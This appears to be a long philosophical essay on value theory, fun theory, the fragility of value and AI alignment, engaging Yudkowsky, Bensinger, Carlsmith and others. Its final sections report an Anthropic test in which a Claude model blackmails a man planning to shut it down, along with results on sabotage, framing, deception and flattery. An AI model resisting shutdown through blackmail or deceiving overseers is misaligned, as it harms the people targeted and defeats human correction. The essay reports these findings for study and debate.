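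Some philosophers compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one simulated. In a 2017 study by Rowland, more than 90% of people chose the real life for a stranger. But Rowland gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. Even someone nearly certain of hedonism may as well pick the real life when she loses nothing by doing so.

### Do we know pleasure's value directly?

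The hedonist's best answer is to attack everyone else's intuitions rather than defend her own. Neil Sinhababu's *The epistemic argument for hedonism* (2024) begins with moral disagreement. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats it as part of a happy ending. If morality is objective, disagreements this large mean that a great many people are badly wrong. So the ways people form moral beliefs are unreliable, and we should keep only those beliefs that come from an unusually reliable source.

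Sinhababu thinks pleasure is the only thing we can reliably tell is valuable in itself. Introspection is a reliable way to learn what an experience is like. He says it shows us that pleasure is good in the same way it shows us that seeing lemon yellow is a bright experience. In his view, people who think sexual pleasure is bad have let guilt or disgust override their introspection. He doesn't claim to prove that friendship and freedom have no value of their own, only that we have no trustworthy evidence that they do.

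This is a clever argument, partly because it makes the unpopularity of hedonism irrelevant. Its weak point is the word "good." Pleasure obviously *feels* good, but that doesn't show that it makes the world better. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith (2022) raises this objection to two versions of the view. If value is something beyond the feeling, hedonists have as much trouble explaining how we detect it as anyone else who believes in such extra properties. If value is the feeling itself, knowing the feeling firsthand doesn't show that it deserves to be called value. Sinhababu holds the second version, comparing "goodness is pleasure" to "water is H2O." To connect goodness and pleasure, he proposes that hope and delight represent moral value by sharing its pleasant character, but he leaves defending that idea for later.

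Sinhababu also assumes that somebody is wrong in any moral disagreement, which Yudkowsky and Bensinger don't have to accept. He uses the history of moral disagreement to arrive at a single principle, though Bensinger draws on much the same history to warn against single principles.

### What a good future would be like

If many things matter, we need an account of how they would fit into a life. Fun theory is meant to provide one. In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky starts from the prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will play computer games. But games take effort too, so people will want programs to play the hard parts for them, and then easier games, until they are staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN." Yudkowsky would rather remove tedious work to make room for better work. In a race, he says, it matters that the other runners are real, that you could lose, and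 that you run on your own strength.

*Serious Stories* is about pain, which fills nearly all great stories. George Orwell suspected that people can only imagine happiness as relief from something worse. Yudkowsky warns that the best story and the best life have different requirements. Still, he thinks that if you can't imagine any story about a utopia that you'd want to read, you may not want to live there.

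Bensinger then asks whether we could abolish pain entirely, as the philosopher David Pearce proposes, or whether a speck of dust in the eye would then feel as bad as torture does now. He guesses that it wouldn't, because people born unable to feel pain don't seem to find a shortage of pleasure unbearable. This is weak evidence, since those people can still be lonely or bereaved. His alternative is to remove the kind of pain that destroys people and make people stronger, so that there are broken legs and broken hearts but "no broken people." This appeals to him more than Pearce's plan, but he suspects he may only be choosing the smaller change, which would be an example of the status quo bias De Brigard describes. He ends the discussion with "I don't know."

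The posts that Bensinger left out of the book are more specific. Yudkowsky condensed them for fiction writers in *31 Laws of Fun* in January 2009. He argues that life should keep offering new things to learn and keep getting better. People should do things with their own minds and with tools they understand, under stable rules, instead of having benevolent gods arrange their lives. They shouldn't have to measure themselves against six billion rivals, when their ancestors lived in bands of about fifty. No one should give them artificially perfect lovers, because dealing with other people is one of the most complicated and valuable things they do. He also thinks that anyone trying to improve the world should change people's surroundings before altering their minds.

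Yudkowsky thinks extra options can make people worse off even if they always refuse them, because a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real. He also thinks a truly better future would shock us. He says Benjamin Franklin would find parts of our world horrifying, though not because it has got worse. For an exercise in *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagined a society that has no science textbooks and treats discussing science in public like giving away the end of a film. A commenter on the laws asked how we know Franklin wouldn't be right to be horrified. Yudkowsky can reply that people in both centuries are trying to answer the same question and that we have got further, but the shock itself is no evidence that a change is an improvement.

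### Is the subject neglected?

Bensinger calls fun theory one of the more neglected uses of value theory, because planning utopias seems naive and attempts to build them have gone terribly. Philosophers have not neglected well-being in general, but his claim is more plausible for detailed pictures of a good life in a transformed world. *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes a discussion of utopia in which people kept returning to dystopia and one participant associated the idea with totalitarianism. Karnofsky had polled people on which utopias appealed to them, and the others in the discussion seemed to find this goofy. He contrasts the subject with auction theory, which has a large research literature.

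The largest exception since Bensinger wrote is *Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom supposes that technology has solved every practical problem and asks what people would then live for. Losing their jobs would be the lesser problem. Even what people usually do outside work could lose its point, because machines might be better at raising children and a drug might replace exercise. His answers include pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, goals people set themselves to have something to strive for, and purposes that come from traditions and other people. Several of these are close to "High Challenge," but Bostrom is more open to the possibility that pleasure could make up for much of the lost purpose.

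"Neglected" is less accurate than it was in 2015, now that a well-known philosopher has written a whole book on the subject. Others have also taken up the worry. *A Philosophical Inquiry Into Whether Utopia Becomes a Trap of Boredom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a small loss of meaning per life adds up to an enormous loss across a vast digital population. But one book and some essays don't make a research field, so Bensinger's claim still looks mostly right.

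### Longer lives and the gift of life

Fun theory also bears on transhumanism, which Bensinger illustrates in a footnote with an argument for investing in research to abolish aging and disease. According to the argument, we could feasibly do this within decades or centuries, and we would then age as little as lobsters and Aldabra giant tortoises appear to. The conclusion is modest, but the argument also requires the premise that much longer lives would be good. Most people will grant this for another healthy decade, but whether another thousand years would be good depends partly on whether we would run out of new things to learn and do.

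In the same note, Bensinger mentions the political philosopher Michael Sandel's objection that tampering too much with our biology would make life feel less like a "gift." Bensinger cites a 2009 survey by Bostrom and Julian Savulescu for arguments on both sides. One reply to Sandel is that malaria comes from nature just as talents do, and nobody feels ungrateful for curing it. Sandel's objection is more plausible against parents choosing their child's traits than against treating the diseases of old age. And if the objection is only about how life would feel, we have to weigh that loss against dying, which most people would consider worse.

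### The journey as part of the outcome

Bensinger's contrast between playing a game and saving a relative resembles one in "High Challenge," where Yudkowsky distinguishes valuing a process through time from valuing a state of the world at one time. Yudkowsky wants a cure for cancer to exist, so he would buy one from an alien for thirty dollars even if he had spent twenty happy years working on his own cure.

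A utility function can range over whole histories, so a single ranking can cover both cases. A commenter on *High Challenge* thinks we don't need histories, because memories of the journey are part of the final state. But memories can be false. Suppose two people remember running the same marathon, and one had the memory implanted this morning. Anyone who would refuse the discovery pill should think the two lives differ in value, and so needs histories to rank them.

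Bensinger's claim that our values are often concentrated in outcomes is substantive if outcomes are end states. But if an outcome includes the journey, with everything done along the way, hardly anyone could deny the claim except those who think some means are wrong however good the resulting history.

The ranking also doesn't specify the weights. A thousand volunteers searching for a lost child might all enjoy the search more if they took a scenic route that slightly raised the chance of finding her dead. Nobody thinks they should take it. But if their enjoyment is part of the outcome and we add it up, the scenic route is the better choice once there are enough volunteers. Yudkowsky says one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have in curing it, but that compares one patient with one researcher, and elsewhere he tells people to multiply. He must either accept the scenic route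 for a large enough group or explain why this kind of enjoyment doesn't add up like other goods.

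## Whether a good future comes about without deliberate effort

Even if people agreed on which outcomes are worth having, they would still have to bring one about. "Value is not an inevitable feature of the world," Bensinger writes, and he thinks creating and preserving it take work. His immediate worry is that short-term goals may not add up to a future anyone wants. Fishermen who each take a few more fish every year can deplete a fishery they all hoped to leave to their children.

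In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues for the much stronger claim that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. You can accept Bensinger's claim and reject Yudkowsky's, since good things might take work even if those doing it don't have to be much like us.

### Intelligence without the right goals

Yudkowsky first has to show that intelligence won't supply good goals by itself. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he considers every mind that a trillion bits of code could describe. There are about two to the trillionth power of them, so the claim that all of them would accept some argument has that many chances to be false. The number of minds doesn't prove much, because some claims are true of all of them, including the claim that a trillion bits can describe each one.

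Yudkowsky's second argument is better. He imagines a mind that accepts an argument at the moment when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts. A copy of that mind has a little gray man under the transistor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the output to −3 volts, so the copy rejects the argument. Nothing in physics forbids building this copy. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that can read its code and overrule the bad parts. He once made a similar mistake, and he includes "Eliezer1996" in his list of people who hoped that an unconstrained AI would become virtuous on its own.

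A mind could be built to reject 2 + 2 = 4, just as one could be built to reject any moral argument. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, a later LessWrong post, makes this point against readers who treat Yudkowsky's essay as a refutation of moral realism. The possibility of such minds is no more evidence against moral facts than it is against arithmetic.

So a realist can grant that the gray man could exist and make the claim only about capable minds. A mind that rejects arithmetic won't build a spaceship, and one that could take over a galaxy must be very good at discovering truths. If some things really are worth pursuing, it should discover that too, and if it is also rational, it will pursue them. On this view, nobody needs to give the machine good goals, because it should find them itself, just as it would find the mass of the electron.

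Yudkowsky replies, in a passage Carlsmith quotes in "An even deeper atheism," that reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Suppose two minds each see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 chance of being red, and the other, starting from odder assumptions, concludes that the chance is 2/7. If most of the balls are red, the second mind will lose its bets. But a mind that wants only paperclips loses nothing by wanting them, and may be excellent at getting them.

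The realist's argument therefore depends on the last step, from seeing that something is worth pursuing to pursuing it. As in the parable of the pebbles, a mind can see this and still not act on it. A realist can call such a mind irrational, but it could still be capable, just as people can run large companies while giving less to charity than they agree they should. Minds could still converge on moral truth, but relying on that would be reckless.

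### Minds with one value missing

Yudkowsky then tries to show that goals can be nearly right and still lead to a worthless future. In *Value is Fragile*, he describes three minds that each have almost all human values but lack one.

The first mind lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. The second enjoys the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but doesn't value subjective experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't quite know whether the third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

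Most people would be appalled by a universe with nobody in it. The second case is less secure, because about half the people in Weijers's study chose the experience machine for a stranger. All three minds lack something large. Carlsmith reports an objection from the researcher Katja Grace that these are quite specific ways of being slightly different from us. The cases don't show that a mind with a slightly weaker taste for novelty would ruin everything. Yudkowsky himself says that not every loss would destroy all value.

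### Would an efficient mind get bored?

Boredom seems to be the value most likely to arise by itself. Any mind has to divide its time between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one, so perhaps any successful mind would get tired of repetition.

Yudkowsky replies in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that human boredom is only one way of exploring, and not the most efficient. Evolution gave us a taste for novelty because exploring was useful, but now we want novelty for its own sake. He contrasts us with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that does whatever will produce the most paperclips. It would research better methods at first, do less research as discoveries became rarer, and then repeat the best method it had found for the rest of its existence.

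Suppose a factory makes 100 paperclips an hour, and an hour spent on research instead has a 1% chance of finding a way to make 102. That hour of research means making 100 fewer paperclips now, but it adds an average of 0.02 to each remaining hour, so it is worth doing if the factory will run for more than 5,000 hours. A machine with billions of years ahead of it would do a great deal of research. But it would need to make each discovery only once, and a million factories could then copy the result, so nearly all of its activity could still be repetition.

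Yudkowsky's dull universe is much more likely if one mind has already beaten its rivals, because a mind whose competitors keep inventing things has to keep learning. But competition rewards learning whether or not the learner enjoys it, so it might produce something like his third case, a universe full of discoveries that nobody enjoys.

Robin Hanson, the economist who founded Overcoming Bias, asked in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom* whether the essay described the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's, since many people are happy to keep winning in the same way for years. Another commenter replied that those people's lives probably vary more than they appear to, and that they couldn't bear to repeat one video game endlessly. The reply seems right about the extreme case, but Hanson's examples suggest that people need much less novelty than Yudkowsky does.

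### Luck and other people's values

Hanson also rejected the conclusion of "Value is Fragile," commenting that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values, or whether good values would become unlikely only in the stage after ours. Evolution produced love and curiosity without anyone steering it toward them.

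Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to us because we judge it by the values it gave us. This explains away the luck, but it doesn't fit well with his claim in *Value is Fragile* that good things come into existence because something already valued them and set out to make them. The first mother who loved her child, for example, wasn't created by anything that valued love.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave rough probabilities that other minds would resemble ours. For an evolved alien species, he rated pleasure and pain as highly probable, human-style boredom as medium and a sense of humor as low. For a paperclip maximizer that arose from self-improving code or careless programming, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and boredom to low. So he accepts that blind processes can produce some of what we value. His claim is more convincing as a prediction about what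 happens once a single set of goals controls everything.

Carlsmith asks what the argument implies about people. The argument is usually a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimizes for it. Someone who always picks the sweetest thing at a fruit stall will eat well, but if he can choose from everything a chemist can make, the sweetest thing won't be fruit. Similarly, two sets of values might agree about ordinary choices and disagree completely about the best possible arrangement of a galaxy.

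This reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so it should apply to humans too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with the best experience repeated forever, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Even two hedonists might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each would then fill the universe with something the other considered almost worthless. If the argument is right, you can trust only yourself with the future, and perhaps only with the values you have now.

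Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create something far better than a future full of paperclips. But he points out that Yudkowsky needs to explain why small differences in values are fatal between humans and AIs but harmless between humans. One explanation may be that all humans would come to agree if they reflected for long enough, but Carlsmith considers this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended.

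Yudkowsky's best reply is to weaken his claim. He says in *In Praise of Boredom* that if aliens had a sense of boredom similar enough to ours, we might each find the other's civilization worth visiting. If similar values are enough, the danger comes from losing a few essentials, such as consciousness, which most humans share. But then an AI wouldn't need an exact copy of our values either.

### Few futures are close to the best

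The philosopher William MacAskill defends a related idea that doesn't depend on hostile or alien machines. In his essay series *Better Futures* (2025), he asks how good the future will be if humanity survives. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organization Forethought.

The first of these, "No Easy Eutopia," argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. A free, rich and peaceful society that most people today would call a utopia could still be making an enormous moral mistake, as earlier societies did when they accepted slavery. It might, for instance, mistreat digital minds or misunderstand what makes a life go well.

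MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If there are ten, and a society gets 80% of the way to the ideal on each, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value. This low figure depends on multiplying the factors; if they were added instead, the society would achieve 80%. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider moral views on which value levels off as the future gets bigger, and argue that on most plausible views, including many of these, few futures are close to the best possible.

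This conclusion is less alarming than Yudkowsky's, because if the best possible future is astronomically good, a future worth a thousandth as much could still be wonderful for everyone in it. Yudkowsky's replaying mind and a happy but unambitious human civilization might both fall far short of the best possible future, but only the replaying mind would be a disaster.

Even if only a narrow range of futures is good, people are also more likely to reach one if they aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compare reaching one to sailing to an uninhabited island. The expedition might succeed because the island is large and close, because the ship navigates well, or because the crew can send out smaller boats and not everyone has to arrive.

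"Convergence and Compromise," the second essay, is about the last two possibilities. People might come to agree on what is good and act on it, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that enough of them will. Alternatively, people with different goals might trade, in which case only some of them need to be aiming at the best outcome. For example, if one group wants to preserve the Earth and another wants to settle distant galaxies, both can get nearly everything they want. Trade could fail if one group seizes all the power, or if groups get their way by threatening to do things that others find horrible.

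Trade also helps with Carlsmith's problem, because people with different values can share the universe instead of fighting over who gets to optimize it. But someone still has to want a good future and bargain for it, so Bensinger is right that it takes work.

### Giving goals to a machine

Bensinger mentions AI as one reason to want a reliable statement of our goals. In "Magical Categories," a 2008 essay about a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky argues against trying to avoid writing such a statement by giving the machine examples. Hibbard wanted to train a simple machine to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then make what it had learned the basic motivation of a more powerful machine. Yudkowsky objected that a tiny molecular smiley face might also count as happiness under the learned rule, and a superintelligence could then fill the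 galaxy with such faces.

Bensinger illustrates the problem with an old story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well on photographs they had held back from training, but it was useless in the field. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Many rules fit any set of examples, and "happiness" seems like an obvious one only because we have human minds.

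In his 2013 post "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Bensinger explains why a superintelligence could know that we didn't mean smiley faces and still not care. He is answering a common objection, and he agrees that the machine would know. But when programmers set its goals, it isn't yet smart enough to work out what they mean. By the time it is, it already has goals, and it will care about the programmers' intentions only if those goals require it. Similarly, humans know that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraception.

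In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that language models have weakened part of this case. If you describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it is good, you get roughly the answer an ordinary person would give. He concludes that people have something close to a usable specification of human values long before anyone has built a superintelligence, and without anyone having to write one down, which philosophers had failed to do for centuries. He does not claim that MIRI predicted AIs would fail to understand human values.

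Yudkowsky and Bensinger replied that GPT-4's answers show only that it has knowledge of human values. They said the hard problem had always been getting those values into a machine's preferences.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. In Bensinger's 2013 story, the machine lacks understanding when its programmers choose its goals. GPT-4 shows that a machine can have that understanding by then, which makes the programmers' job easier. They still have to make the machine act on what it understands, and its judgments have to stay accurate when a much smarter system searches for outcomes that the machine will approve of. A machine that agrees with us about everyday cases might still rate a worthless outcome highly, as in the smiley-face example.

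### Do trained values carry over?

In a fictional test by Anthropic, one of its Claude models learns that a man named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, the model writes that using this information "could be considered blackmail", but decides that its mission is more important and uses it anyway.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior away. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

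| Training | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right action every time and barely helped. "Magical Categories" would lead you to expect this, since many rules fit the same good behavior. Explaining the reasons for the actions seems to have narrowed down the rules. The quality of the explanations also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehavior rose to 19%.

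The advice training is the best evidence that values can carry over, because the model only talked to people about their problems in training but had to act on its own in the tests. The model also did best on a broader audit. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

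In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These results are encouraging, but the researchers also made a worrying finding that Claude misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues add that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

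In another Anthropic project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods to fix ten known failures, including deception and flattery. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the agents found fixes for all ten. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people had already identified these failures and knew how to measure them, and an unknown gap in a machine's values is harder to fix.

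Some trained models may already be about as close to human values as humans are to one another. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a typical human would want. He called it a close call and leaned toward Claude, but he remained very worried about future systems. It is reasonable to hold both views, because no current model has had the power to rearrange the world according to its values. Good behavior today is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen under the extreme optimization that Yudkowsky and Carlsmith discuss.

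Anthropic's most recent assessment gives less reason for optimism than the blackmail results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice training, which stood out among the many methods that Kutasov and colleagues tried. But developers can't assume a value will carry over just because a model shows it in training. Lindsey also says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it may become harder to tell a model that cares about the right things from one that only knows which answer people want.
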